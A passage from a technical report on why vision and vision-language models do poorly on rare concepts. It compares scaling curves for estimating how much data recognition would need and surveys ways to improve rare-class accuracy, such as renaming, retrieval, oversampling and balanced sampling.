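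$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. A model that gets that one example wrong will probably get the whole subpopulation wrong, which lowers accuracy by τ₁.

Feldman calculates how much error rises when a learner doesn't fit examples that are the only one from their subpopulation, using a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are of this type, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. Fitting none of them would therefore raise the error by 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. With ten equally common labels, guessing would remove a tenth of that increase, leaving about 7 points. The best possible error is about 15%, so the learner's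 error would be about 22%.

Some of these single examples come from subpopulations so rare that learning them is useless, while others come from subpopulations with a frequency near 1/*n*, which will probably appear again. The learner can't distinguish the two, so it has to memorise both. If no subpopulations had frequencies near 1/*n*, ignoring the single examples would hardly reduce accuracy.

For images, Feldman must also assume that a model's answer for one picture tends to match its answers for other pictures in the same subpopulation. The weaker this link, the less accuracy the model loses by not memorising.

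#### Testing the theory on images

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this by measuring how much each training picture affects the network's answers. A picture's *memorisation score* is the probability that a network classifies it correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. Its *influence* on a test picture is the same difference in the probability of classifying the test picture correctly.

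The researchers trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on two smaller datasets, CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, using a random 70% of the data each time. This let them compare networks trained with a given picture to networks trained without it. Retraining without each picture in turn would have taken millions of runs.

About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. In 1,641 pairs of ImageNet pictures, a memorised training picture raised the chance of getting a test picture of the same class right by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 2.9% of the test pictures, most of which appeared in only one pair.

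In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs. Removing the training pictures in those pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, cut accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all the loss was on the paired test pictures, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. The theory predicts this, since an example of a rare variety should help with that variety and little else.

Some of the effect comes from flaws in the datasets. When the influence was above 0.4, the two pictures in a pair were almost always near-copies or from the same set of photos. But over 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those were different photos of similar things. MNIST, which has many examples of each digit and little variety, had only 35 pairs.

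*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples also help with new combinations of features, which would make each one more valuable than in Feldman's model. But Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, point out that the theory doesn't separate rare but valid examples from wrong labels. This matters when planning a collection, because adding pictures with the same labelling mistakes won't remove the errors those mistakes cause.

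### The bias towards common classes

A classifier with a fixed list of labels has another reason to do badly on rare classes, which is that it learns how common each class is. Its last layer usually adds a constant *b*ₖ to the score of each class. Raising *b*ₖ slightly changes the training loss at a rate of *p*ₖ − 1 for a picture of class *k* and *p*ₖ for any other picture, where *p*ₖ is the probability the classifier gives to the class. At the lowest loss these rates add up to zero, so

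$$\text{average } p_k \text{ over the training pictures} = \frac{n_k}{n}$$

The classifier therefore gives each class an average probability equal to its share of the training data. For a new picture *x*, an ideal classifier would combine this with what the picture shows:

$$\frac{P(\text{rare} \mid x)}{P(\text{common} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{rare})}{P(x \mid \text{common})} \times \frac{n_{\text{rare}}}{n_{\text{common}}}$$

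In ImageNet-LT, the largest class has 256 times as many pictures as the smallest. Suppose a blurry picture could plausibly belong only to one of these two classes, and it fits the rare class 20 times as well as the common one. The classifier gives the rare class a probability of 20/276, or 7%. On a test with equal numbers of both classes, the right probability would be 95%. If the picture were clear enough to fit the rare class 10,000 times as well, the classifier would still choose correctly, with 98% confidence. The bias toward the common class mostly affects unclear pictures, and it is weaker in CLIP.

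This bias depends on the ratio between classes rather than the number of examples. Doubling the whole dataset leaves the ratio unchanged, while doubling only the rare class doubles its ratio to the others. Accuracy can therefore follow a different curve in each case, so someone who intends to collect only night snake images should measure how accuracy changes when only those images increase.

### Three curves from the same starting point

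Suppose a model is 45% accurate on a concept, and its accuracy rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in examples, in line with the log-linear trend measured for some CLIP models. The target is 85%. Let *m* be the number of examples needed divided by the number available now, and let *A* be accuracy as a fraction.

**Log-linear.** Accuracy is 0.45 + 0.10 log₁₀ *m*. The missing 40 points take four tenfold increases, so *m* = 10⁴.

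**Logistic.** The log odds of a correct answer rise in a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A} = \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} + k\log_{10} m$$

The slope of *A* is *kA*(1 − *A*), so *k* = 0.10 / (0.45 × 0.55) = 0.404. The log odds have to rise from −0.201 to 1.735. That takes 1.936 / 0.404 = 4.79 tenfold increases, so *m* is about 6 × 10⁴.

**Power law in error.** Each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining errors:

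$$1-A = 0.55\,m^{-\beta}$$

At the start, the error falls by 0.55 × β × ln 10 per tenfold increase in *m*. Setting this to 0.10 gives β = 0.079. To cut the error from 55% to 15%, *m* must be (0.55 / 0.15)^(1/0.079), or about 1.4 × 10⁷.

With 1,000 examples now, the three curves call for 10 million, 62 million and 14 billion examples. The last figure is more than the 12.8 billion image-text pairs in all of DataComp. Yet near the starting point the curves are almost the same:

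| Examples compared with now | Log-linear | Logistic | Power law in error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ÷ 1,000 | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| ÷ 100 | 25% | 27% | 21% |
| ÷ 10 | 35% | 35% | 34% |
| Same | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| × 10 | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| × 100 | 65% | 65% | 62% |
| × 10,000 | 85% | 80% | 73% |
| × 1,000,000 | 105% | 90% | 82% |

### Where the curves fail

The log-linear curve can't be right everywhere, because it passes 100% accuracy at about 316,000 times the starting number of examples and drops below zero at about one 32,000th of it. The problem also arises at real dataset sizes, since the line fitted earlier to the largest LAION-400M model reaches 100% at about 42 million examples, roughly a tenth of that dataset. With very few examples, accuracy should level off near chance, which is 50% for a choice between two equally common classes.

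A logistic curve stays between 0 and 100%, but it still implies that enough data would eliminate every error. Wrong test labels and unclear pictures usually prevent this. A common solution is to add a minimum error ε to the power law, giving *Cm*^(−β) + ε. If the minimum error in the example were 10%, limiting accuracy to 90%, the same starting accuracy and slope would require about 8 billion times the data. If it were 15%, the model would never reach 85%.

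In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) fitted this kind of curve to a model trained on 100 billion image-text pairs. The model's ImageNet error was 24.9% and the curve's minimum was 23.3%, so according to the curve, further training of the same kind would never bring it to 85% accuracy. The minimum depends on the model and its data, and was 26.7% with only a billion different pairs.

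Researchers don't agree on which curve to use for CLIP. *Model Steering* (2025) fits ImageNet error against computing power using a power law with no minimum error. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) uses a curve that levels off at both ends. The second curve is more realistic, but it has more parameters to estimate.

### Telling the curves apart

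An easy first check is to plot accuracy, the log odds of a correct prediction, and the logarithm of the error rate, each against the logarithm of the number of examples. The first plot is a straight line if the relation is log-linear, the second if it is logistic, and the third if it is a power law with no minimum error.

The data can distinguish the three curves only if it covers a wide enough range of example counts. Within a factor of ten of the starting count, the curves differ by little more than a percentage point, and measuring one accuracy to within a point takes about 9,600 test pictures. Training on a hundredth or a thousandth of the examples takes little compute and makes the curves much easier to tell apart. It can rule out a curve that fits badly at the low end, but it gives little information about the maximum accuracy.

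Estimating the maximum accuracy requires results close to it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that estimates of the minimum error from repeated fits to small models vary greatly until the curve starts to flatten. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives an example from language models in which the real curve levelled off near 0.65. A power law predicted a maximum score of 1.0, while an S-shaped curve predicted 0.645.

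It's also best to vary the number of examples of the same concepts. The CLIP trend compares different concepts, and the common ones may be easier to recognize. In all ten of those models, accuracy rose more between the two highest frequency bins than between the two lowest, whereas a power law in error predicts the opposite. That could be evidence against the power law, but undercounting rare concepts could produce the same pattern.

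A smooth average curve can also mislead, because it may not describe any one task. *EdgeBench* (2026), which tests AI agents rather than image models, finds that an S-shaped curve fits better as more tasks are averaged. On some individual curves, performance even worsens for a while as data is added, and *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, shows that standard formulas fit these curves poorly.

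The most useful test is to fit each curve to results from smaller training sets and see how well it predicts results from the largest ones. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) tested four curves this way on seven vision tasks. When fitted to results from up to 10% of ImageNet, an arctangent curve best predicted the accuracy reached with larger training sets, with a typical error of 3 percentage points. But it predicted that reaching 67% accuracy would take 4.5 million images, when it actually took about 900,000.

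A small error in accuracy causes a large error in the estimated number of examples where the curve is nearly flat. If accuracy rises by *b* points per tenfold increase in examples, an error of *e* points changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(*e*/*b*). With a slope of 10, an error of 3 points doubles or halves the estimate. On the power-law curve above, the slope falls to 2.7 at 85% accuracy, so the same error changes the estimate by a factor of about 13.

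Mahmood and colleagues found no curve that was best for every task, so they suggest fitting several and using the lowest and highest estimates as a range for the number of examples needed. For image classification, the range included the number actually needed over 80% of the time. For detecting objects in 3D driving scenes, it did so 88% of the time when they fitted the curves to a tenth of the data. However, that range was wide, running from about half the number needed to 31 times as many.

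## Estimating how much data robust recognition would need

The log-linear curve gives the simplest estimate of how many more examples a concept needs. If accuracy rises by *b* points with each tenfold increase, gaining Δ points takes Δ/*b* tenfold increases. The number of examples therefore has to grow by a factor of

$$m = 10^{\Delta/b}$$

### A worked estimate

Suppose a concept appears in 2,000 of the 400 million image-text pairs in a dataset, or one in 200,000. If accuracy has to rise from 45% to 85% and *b* is 10, as in the comparison of the three curves, the concept needs 10,000 times as many images, or 20 million. If it still appears in one pair in 200,000, the dataset would need 4 trillion pairs to include that many images of the concept. This is 40 times the size of WebLI-100B, a Google dataset of 100 billion pairs and the largest reported in 2025.

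These inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on *b*:

| Points per tenfold increase (*b*) | Growth needed for 40 points | Images of the concept | Pairs at one in 200,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 4.6 million times | 9.3 billion | 1,900 trillion |
| 8 | 100,000 times | 200 million | 40 trillion |
| 10 | 10,000 times | 20 million | 4 trillion |
| 12 | 2,200 times | 4.3 million | 860 billion |
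| 20 | 100 times | 200,000 | 40 billion |

Even a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot. The data would need to grow 28,000 times if *b* is 9 instead of 10, and 4,300 times if it is 11.

The slope and the starting accuracy should also come from the same model. The LAION-400M models started at higher accuracy, so their slopes of only about 6 are less hopeless than they look in the table. For the middle-sized model, the fitted line predicts about 68% accuracy on a concept with 2,000 examples. Reaching 85% would then take about 740 times as many examples, or 1.5 million images of the concept in a dataset of 300 billion pairs.

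Small gains need much less data. With a slope of 10, a 10-point gain takes 20,000 images, which someone might collect by searching for the concept directly. The figure of 4 billion pairs applies only if they enlarge the whole dataset without searching for the concept.

### The argument for exponential data

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that models need exponentially more data on a concept for linear gains in accuracy. A stronger claim is that recognising almost anything, almost anywhere, would take more data than anyone could collect. That claim needs four premises:

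1. Accuracy on a concept follows the logarithm of its frequency.
2. The web's long tail persists as datasets grow.
3. The relation found by comparing different concepts also holds when someone adds data on one concept.
4. Models have no cheaper way to learn a concept than from more web examples.

Udandarao and colleagues take their results as a sign that training has to become more efficient, and they don't recommend collecting trillions of pairs. In the slides for their conference talk, they advise accepting the web's long tail and looking for better ways to choose data and train on it.

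#### Whether accuracy follows the logarithm of frequency

This holds well for averages over many concepts but poorly for individual ones. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* also reports that some frequent ImageNet classes have low accuracy, so having many examples isn't always enough.

The estimate also extrapolates to a target of 85%, which is above every point used to fit the lines, since no frequency bin averaged more than 77% for any of the ten CLIP models. Replacing the log-linear curve with a logistic or power-law curve wouldn't necessarily help, because both imply that reaching 85% from the same starting point would take more data.

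#### Whether the long tail persists

There is good evidence that some kinds of data remain rare even in very large datasets. Seven of the less common languages in WebLI-100B, including Hindi and Swahili, together make up only 0.8% of its web pages, while English makes up 35%. Deliberately balancing a dataset doesn't remove this imbalance either, as MetaCLIP's query counts showed.

But a concept whose share of the data stays the same can still become common as the dataset grows. At one pair in 200,000, the concept in the example would have 500,000 images in WebLI-100B, and the line would predict an accuracy of 69%. A concept that appears once in a billion pairs would still have only about 100 images.

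Concepts that are rare on the web may also seldom come up in use, so a model could answer most users' questions correctly without learning the rarest ones. The argument is much stronger if "robust" means accurate on every concept.

### From different concepts to one concept

The slope comes from comparing concepts such as dogs and night snakes at a single point in time. Using it to plan data collection assumes that night snakes would follow the same line if someone added pictures of them. Their recognition could improve faster or slower than the slope predicts.

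If common concepts are also easier to recognise, the slope across concepts is steeper than the gain from adding examples. Suppose 4 of the 10 points per tenfold increase come from that difference in difficulty. Adding examples would then gain only 6 points per tenfold increase, and reaching the 40-point target would take 4.6 million times the data instead of 10,000 times.

Random counting errors make the measured slope too shallow. If the true counts have a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the measured slope is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the true slope. A measured slope of 10 would then correspond to a true slope of 12.5, and reaching the target would take about 1,600 times as much data.

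Enlarging a whole dataset also adds pictures of related things. LAION-400M is about 125 times as large as CC-3M, so a concept with 10 to 100 matched pairs in CC-3M would have roughly 1,000 to 10,000 in LAION-400M if its share stayed the same. With the ViT-B-16 encoder, concepts with that many pairs in CC-3M averaged 39% accuracy, which is about what the CC-3M line would have predicted for LAION-400M. The LAION-400M model with the same encoder averaged 71%. The CC-3M line therefore predicted accuracy for the larger dataset poorly, though the datasets also differ in other ways, including their captions.

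#### Adding examples of the same classes

Kempf and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to what someone collecting data would do. They started with training data that lacked the test classes in one style, then added 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the available pictures of those classes in that style, keeping the total dataset the same size.

For four of the five styles, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of pictures, and the last fifth of them helped about as much as the first. This is better than the log-linear relation predicts, but it can't continue for long, because at the rate measured for sketches, the model would reach 100% accuracy with about 4.4 times as many sketches.

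The exception was quickdraw, a set of very simple doodles, where the relation was log-linear. Kempf and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP couldn't generalise to the doodles at all from other styles. If so, the log-linear relation may better describe cases where a model learns something almost from scratch than cases where it builds on its earlier training. These experiments added a new style for familiar classes, so they don't show what would happen with a class that was rare in every style.

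### Training on 100 billion pairs

Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest direct test of adding data. They took random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from WebLI-100B and trained models on each sample and on the full dataset. Each model trained on 100 billion examples in total, which meant 100 passes through the smallest dataset, ten through the middle one or one through the full one. This kept the amount of computing the same and isolated the value of new pairs over repeated ones.

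The researchers applied no quality or language filters to these datasets, but removed pictures that also appeared in any of over 90 common tests. The table shows errors for the largest of their three model sizes. In the geolocation test, the model had to identify where a photo came from after training on ten labelled examples per place. Dollar Street contains photos of household items from around the world.

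| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Dollar Street, geolocation | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Dollar Street, naming objects | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Finding captions in Telugu | 96.4% | 73.1% | 65.3% |

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs lowered the ImageNet error by only 0.7 points. The difference between the two datasets was statistically significant across the tests of cultural diversity (*p* = 0.002) but not across the older, mostly Western tests (*p* = 0.9).

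The small ImageNet gain doesn't mean that a tenfold increase in examples is worth only 0.7 points, because the model trained on 10 billion pairs had seen each of them ten times. To estimate the effect of increasing both data and training, we can follow the largest model as it goes through the full dataset once. These are its accuracies along the way:

| Different pairs seen | ImageNet | Finding captions in Telugu |
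|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 billion | 66.0% | 7.5% |
| 10 billion | 70.5% | 17.5% |
| 33 billion | 73.4% | 27.4% |
| 100 billion | 75.1% | 34.7% |

On ImageNet, the slope falls from 8.6 points per tenfold increase in data to 5.6 and then 3.5. In Telugu, which makes up 0.036% of the pages, the slope is about 19 points for the first two steps and 15 for the last. Adding data therefore helps the rare language much more, and the benefit shrinks more slowly. No single value of *b* fits both tests, or even the whole ImageNet curve.

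Most of the ImageNet gain came without new images. Repeating the 10-billion-pair dataset ten times raised accuracy from 70.4% to 74.4%, and new pairs raised it only slightly higher. New pairs helped more in Telugu, where accuracy reached 34.7% with them and 26.9% with repetition.

The benefit still depends on how rare the language is. Māori makes up 0.001% of the pages, which suggests the full dataset has about a million Māori pairs. Even so, the largest model found the right Māori caption for only about 1% of pictures, and training on ten times as many different pairs didn't help.

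#### Places and incomes

Something other than the number of different pairs seen in training probably explains part of the geolocation gain. After 10 billion training examples, the model trained on the 10-billion-pair dataset and the one trained on the full dataset had seen about the same number of different pairs, since neither had needed to repeat any. Yet the full-dataset model was already 5.0 points more accurate, close to its 5.4-point lead at the end of training. The early gap was similar for the smallest model size, but for the middle size the gap grew from 1.6 points to 5.8.

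A model might also improve at geolocation by learning what kitchens look like in different countries, without getting better at recognising the stoves in them. On Dollar Street, the largest model's error in naming objects fell by only 1.2 points. For homes in the lowest income group, its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 34.1%, while the middle-sized model's fell from 35.7% to 33.7%. Even with a hundred billion training pairs, the largest model scored 66.1% in the highest income group, 32 points more than in the lowest.

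The choice of image-caption pairs can matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs with well-matched captions and compared them with 5 billion random English pairs. Training on the filtered pairs lowered the error on bird species from 27.4% to 22.0% but raised the geolocation error on Dollar Street from 72.5% to 82.8%. A second filter, a classifier trained on web data, raised the error on landmarks around the world from 44.2% to 70.2%. But it slightly improved object naming on Dollar Street, so losing cultural variety doesn't always make a model worse at recognising everyday objects.

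Filtering therefore changes the requirement calculated earlier. If a filter removes half of all pairs but nine-tenths of the pictures of a concept, the concept's share falls to a fifth of what it was, so reaching the same number of examples would take five times as many filtered pairs as unfiltered ones.

### Cheaper ways to learn

The claim that models have no way to learn from fewer examples is the weakest of the four premises, because a larger image encoder can replace some of the data. The LAION-400M models gained 12 points from a larger encoder. At a slope of 6 points per tenfold increase in data, the same gain would have taken about 100 times as many examples.

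Changing how often a model sees the existing examples also helps. When Wang and colleagues raised each of the seven rare languages to 1% of the training examples, a model trained on 10 billion pairs had an average retrieval error of 72.0% on those languages, compared with 75.0% for a model trained on 100 billion pairs without this change. The change raised the ImageNet error of the model trained on 10 billion pairs slightly, from 29.7% to 30.5%.

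Once a model has a good image encoder, labelled pictures can be far more useful than web pairs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that a simple classifier trained on CLIP's vectors with 16 labelled pictures per ImageNet class, or 16,000 in total, matched zero-shot CLIP. However, the encoder had already learned from 400 million pairs.

People can learn from even fewer examples. In the same paper, people saw one example of each cat and dog breed, and almost all of their improvement was on pictures they had been unsure about. The researchers conclude that people learn from a few examples very differently from the methods they tried with CLIP. The comparison shows that learning a new concept needn't take thousands of pictures of that concept. But people have years of experience seeing animals, so a model might still need a great deal of earlier training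 before it could learn from one picture.

Recent chatbots have also improved faster than a fixed slope would suggest. On WorldVQA, Anthropic's best published score rose by 20 points between January and July 2026. With a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in data, that gain would take about 100 times the data, and Anthropic's training data is unlikely to have grown that much in six months. Developers don't publish their concept counts, so the gain could have come from larger models, better training or data collected specifically for rare things.

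These alternatives weaken the conclusion that robust recognition needs trillions of web pairs, but data on rare concepts is still necessary. Performance on the rare languages in WebLI-100B improved with more frequent sampling and with more pairs, and combining the two gave the lowest average error, 70.1%.

### Combinations of concept and setting

So far the estimate covers a concept only in common settings. Recognising it in every setting could take far more data. In the worked example, the concept has 2,000 images among 400 million pairs. If a setting appears in one pair in 1,000 and is unrelated to the concept, only about two of the 2,000 images will show the concept in that setting.

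The number of pairs *N* needed for *n* examples of a combination is

$$N = \frac{n}{p_a\,p_b\,e^{\text{PMI}}}$$

where *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the shares of pairs that contain the concept and the setting. Getting 2,000 images of this combination would take 400 billion pairs. If the concept and setting appear together a hundred times less often than chance predicts, like the broom and the beach, it would take 40 trillion.

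Each new property also multiplies the number of combinations. With 4,000 concepts, 20 places, 5 kinds of light and 5 styles, there are 2 million combinations. Covering each one with 100 images would take 200 million images, even if they were spread perfectly evenly. If a model could learn each concept, place, kind of light and style separately, it would have only 4,030 things to learn, which would take 403,000 images at 100 images each.

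Web data is far from covering all the combinations. Uselis and colleagues made a grid of nouns and adjectives from LAION-400M captions and found most of its cells empty. Even pairs of ordinary words, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", were rare or missing. More captions would fill some of these cells, but others might stay empty in any dataset of realistic size.

#### How recombination could reduce the requirement

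A model doesn't need an example of every combination if it represents each combination as the sum of its parts. Suppose the vector for a red circle is the vector for "red" plus the vector for "circle". Subtracting the vector for a blue circle from the vector for a red circle gives the difference between red and blue. Adding that difference to the vector for a blue square gives the vector for a red square, even if the model has never seen one.

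Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations for each value of each property are then enough to classify all the rest correctly. With 100 objects and 100 settings, that means 200 combinations instead of 10,000. The proof requires that the vectors add up exactly and that the values are sufficiently independent. Such independence is harder to achieve when there are many values.

Real models only partly meet these conditions. The researchers tested CLIP and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, on simple or computer-generated pictures, using two combinations per value. At least one of the models was over 90% accurate on some properties, including colour and background, but neither was consistently good on all properties. Classifiers trained on the encoders' vectors kept getting more accurate on unseen combinations as the researchers included more combinations in the training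 data.

Wiedemer and colleagues got more encouraging results with new combinations of objects. Their use of the geometric mean suggests that recognition could be improved with relatively few new examples if they are of the rarer object. If one object has 100 examples and the other has a million, multiplying either count by ten raises their geometric mean by the same amount, but this takes 900 new examples of the rare object or 9 million of the common one. They expect similar results for objects against different backgrounds but tested only combinations of objects.

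Experiments with image styles give a rough measure of how much recombination can reduce the data needed. Kempf and colleagues trained a CLIP model almost entirely on photos, and it recognised 19.5% of sketches. A model also trained on sketches of the tested classes recognised 44.3%. Adding other styles, and sketches only of unrelated things, closed about 70% of this gap.

A variety of settings in the training data can therefore replace many of the missing combinations, but not all. Kempf and colleagues had to add all the available sketches of the tested classes to close the rest of the gap. Recombination hardly worked for the quickdraw doodles. The researchers found that CLIP's internal features for the doodles had little in common with its features for other styles, so what it had learned from photos and paintings didn't carry over. A setting that looks very different from the rest of the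 training data, such as a thermal image of a road at night, may also need its own examples of each concept.

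## Raising accuracy on rare concepts with the data at hand

Collecting new pictures of a rare concept can be slow and expensive, but several methods raise accuracy using existing models and data. They range in cost from only changing the names given to the model, which costs a few cents, to generating millions of pictures and training a new model on them.

### Use a more common name

A model may have learned a concept mostly under a name other than its class name. REAL-Prompt, a method from Parashar and colleagues, replaces each class name with its most frequent synonym in the training captions, such as "ATM" for "cash machine". ChatGPT generates the synonyms, which costs about $0.10 for 1,000 classes. Some are too broad. For "tiger", ChatGPT listed "big cat", which CLIP could confuse with "tabby cat", another ImageNet class. A filter compares the text vectors of the names and drops synonyms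 too close to another class.

For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, average accuracy on the least frequent fifth of classes rose from 52.5% to 56.9% across nine test sets. The other classes also gained 2.1 points. The method helps only when a better name for a class exists, and accuracy on birds rose by just 0.2 points.

Renaming can also help image generators. When the researchers asked SD-XL for a "thorn apple", it drew an apple with thorns, but when they asked for "datura", it drew the right flower.

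### Train a small classifier on retrieved pictures

REAL-Linear, from the same paper, also uses pictures that are already in the training data:

1. Find all the captions that contain any synonym of the class name.
2. Rank them by how similar their vectors are to the average vector of the synonyms.
3. Download the pictures for the top 500 captions in each class.
4. Train a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors for these pictures and for the class names, leaving CLIP itself unchanged.
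5. Add the classifier's weights to those of the zero-shot classifier.

For ImageNet, this takes half a million pictures, 25 gigabytes of storage, six hours of retrieval and two minutes of training. Even 100 pictures per class may be enough, since increasing the number to 500 added only 0.9 points.

The table gives average accuracy over the nine test sets, with the least frequent fifth of classes counted as rare.

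| CLIP model | Method | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LAION-400M | Original names | 65.7% | 52.5% |
| | REAL-Prompt | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| | REAL-Linear | 72.5% | 56.0% |
| LAION-2B | Original names | 68.6% | 58.4% |
| | REAL-Prompt | 69.8% | 61.8% |
| | REAL-Linear | 76.2% | 63.6% |

REAL-Linear raised accuracy on rare classes, but it helped common classes more, so the gap between them widened. With the LAION-400M model, rare classes did slightly better with REAL-Prompt alone. The retrieved pictures of rare classes are probably fewer or less accurate. The results on satellite images, which are rare in LAION, fit this explanation, since accuracy fell from 57.5% with REAL-Prompt to 51.5% with REAL-Linear. Accuracy on aircraft types rose from 18.0% to 29.6%.

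The new classifier has a fixed list of classes, so adding one means retrieving more pictures and training it again.

### Look things up when answering

A chatbot that can't identify something from memory may still find it in a reference work. *Think Before You Link* let models search English Wikipedia up to 20 times before choosing the article that matched a name in an illustrated text.

The researchers compared two 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, one that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. They also compared searching by keyword with searching by meaning. The table shows how many points each kind of search added. The rare entities are the 5% with Wikipedia articles in the fewest languages.

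| Version | Search | All entities | Rare entities |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Without reasoning | Keywords | −4.9 | +12.6 |
| With reasoning | Keywords | +1.7 | +12.2 |
| With reasoning | Meaning | +3.8 | +18.8 |

The version without reasoning made more than three searches per question and didn't reason about the results between searches. For common entities, irrelevant results often caused it to miss questions it would otherwise have got right. They did less harm for rare entities, because it knew little about them to begin with. Reasoning without search made no significant difference on rare entities.

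Chatbots' stated confidence is a poor guide to their mistakes, so it is risky to search only when a model says it is unsure. Using a model that reasons is safer, though it takes more computing on every question. The model also has to be large enough, because search lowered the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter models even with reasoning.

This task is easier than identifying something from a picture alone, because the text gives the model a name to search for and every right answer has an English Wikipedia article. Still, in 72% of the best system's errors, the search never found the right article. A model looking at an unlabelled photo has to describe it before it can search, so if it mistakes a night snake for a rattlesnake, it will search for the wrong species.

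### Correct for class proportions when fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on labelled pictures can lower its accuracy on rare classes if other classes have far more pictures. In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chatbots on ten common and ten rare classes from each of six datasets. In the food dataset, the common classes had 750 pictures each and the rare ones had five. Fine-tuning lowered overall accuracy on the food pictures from 86.4% to 81.9%, with about 98% on common classes and 65.7% on rare ones afterwards. Anyone who fine-tunes a model should therefore compare each class's accuracy before and after.

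One way to raise accuracy on rare classes is *oversampling*, which repeats their pictures until every class has the same number of training examples. Another, which needs no retraining, is to change the prompts. In one experiment, the prompts described what each class looks like, and the model did better on rare classes when researchers tested it with different descriptions from those used in training.

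They suggest that fine-tuning ties the original descriptions to a bias towards common classes, so new descriptions let the model draw more on its earlier training. To test this, they reduced the effect of fine-tuning inside the network. Removing it completely raised accuracy on rare aircraft from 34.3% to 77.7%, and changing the descriptions then didn't help further. This is good evidence that the model still contained the information needed to recognise them.

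The table gives accuracy on the rare classes. The figures for new descriptions are averages over several alternative prompts.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Oversampling | New descriptions | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Food | 65.7% | 69.9% | 71.7% | 75.5% |
| Birds | 40.8% | 57.4% | 46.3% | 58.3% |
| Aircraft | 35.5% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 48.8% |
| Dogs | 57.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet | 45.3% | 48.5% | 47.9% | 54.4% |
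| Plants | 9.8% | 19.2% | 13.6% | 28.7% |

Oversampling lowered accuracy on common classes by less than 2 points on every dataset. New descriptions barely lowered it on food, but lowered it by about 7 points on birds and plants. Averaging the model's scores over several descriptions roughly halved the drop. With thousands of classes, though, the descriptions might not fit in a prompt.

#### When the assumed proportions are wrong

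A simpler correction for an ordinary classifier is to divide each class's probability by its share of the training data, then rescale the results to add up to one. For the blurry picture that could belong to a rare class or a common one, this raises the rare class's probability from 7% to 95%, which is right only if the two classes are equally common in the pictures the classifier is used on.

*Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that train CLIP further on its own guesses about unlabelled pictures. These methods usually assume that all classes are the same size and spread the guesses evenly over them. When some classes are much larger than others, many pictures from the large classes therefore get the label of a rare class. On a set of satellite images, one method increased the number of such mistakes from 428 to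 1,060.

When the largest class had 50 times as many pictures as the smallest, four of the seven existing methods had lower average accuracy than zero-shot CLIP, which scored 59.1%. The best of the seven scored 61.7%, and Chen and colleagues' method, MARS, scored 67.2%. MARS uses the original CLIP as a reference. If a guess has changed from CLIP's original choice but the picture looks more like that choice, MARS restores it.

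### Balance the training data

The methods so far start from a trained model. Balancing changes how often a model sees each concept during its original training, so it usually requires training a new model.

MetaCLIP's cap of 20,000 image-text pairs per query works by random selection. If *t* is the cap and a query matches *count* pairs, each pair stays in the dataset with probability

$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{t}{\text{count}}\right)$$

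Suppose "dog" matches 2 million pairs and "tailed frog" matches 40. If *p* is 0.01 for dogs and 1 for tailed frogs, about 20,000 dog pairs and all 40 tailed frog pairs remain. This reduces the ratio of dog pairs to tailed frog pairs from 50,000 to about 500.

This is a large improvement, but the data is still long-tailed because the rule can't add pairs to the many queries that have fewer than 50. A pair that matches several queries also gets a separate chance to stay for each one. For example, a pair whose caption mentions a dog and a tailed frog is certain to stay, so the dataset can end up with more than 20,000 dogs.

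#### Balancing each batch

Ghosh and colleagues tried a similar cap on DataConcept, using its picture tags. A small CLIP model trained on the capped data scored 5.3% on Let It Wag!, compared with 5.1% for random sampling, but its average over all the classification tests fell from 28.2% to 26.9%.

They got better results by balancing every batch. Their method, concept-aware batch sampling, draws 20,480 random pairs and chooses 4,096 of them one at a time, always taking the pair with the highest score:

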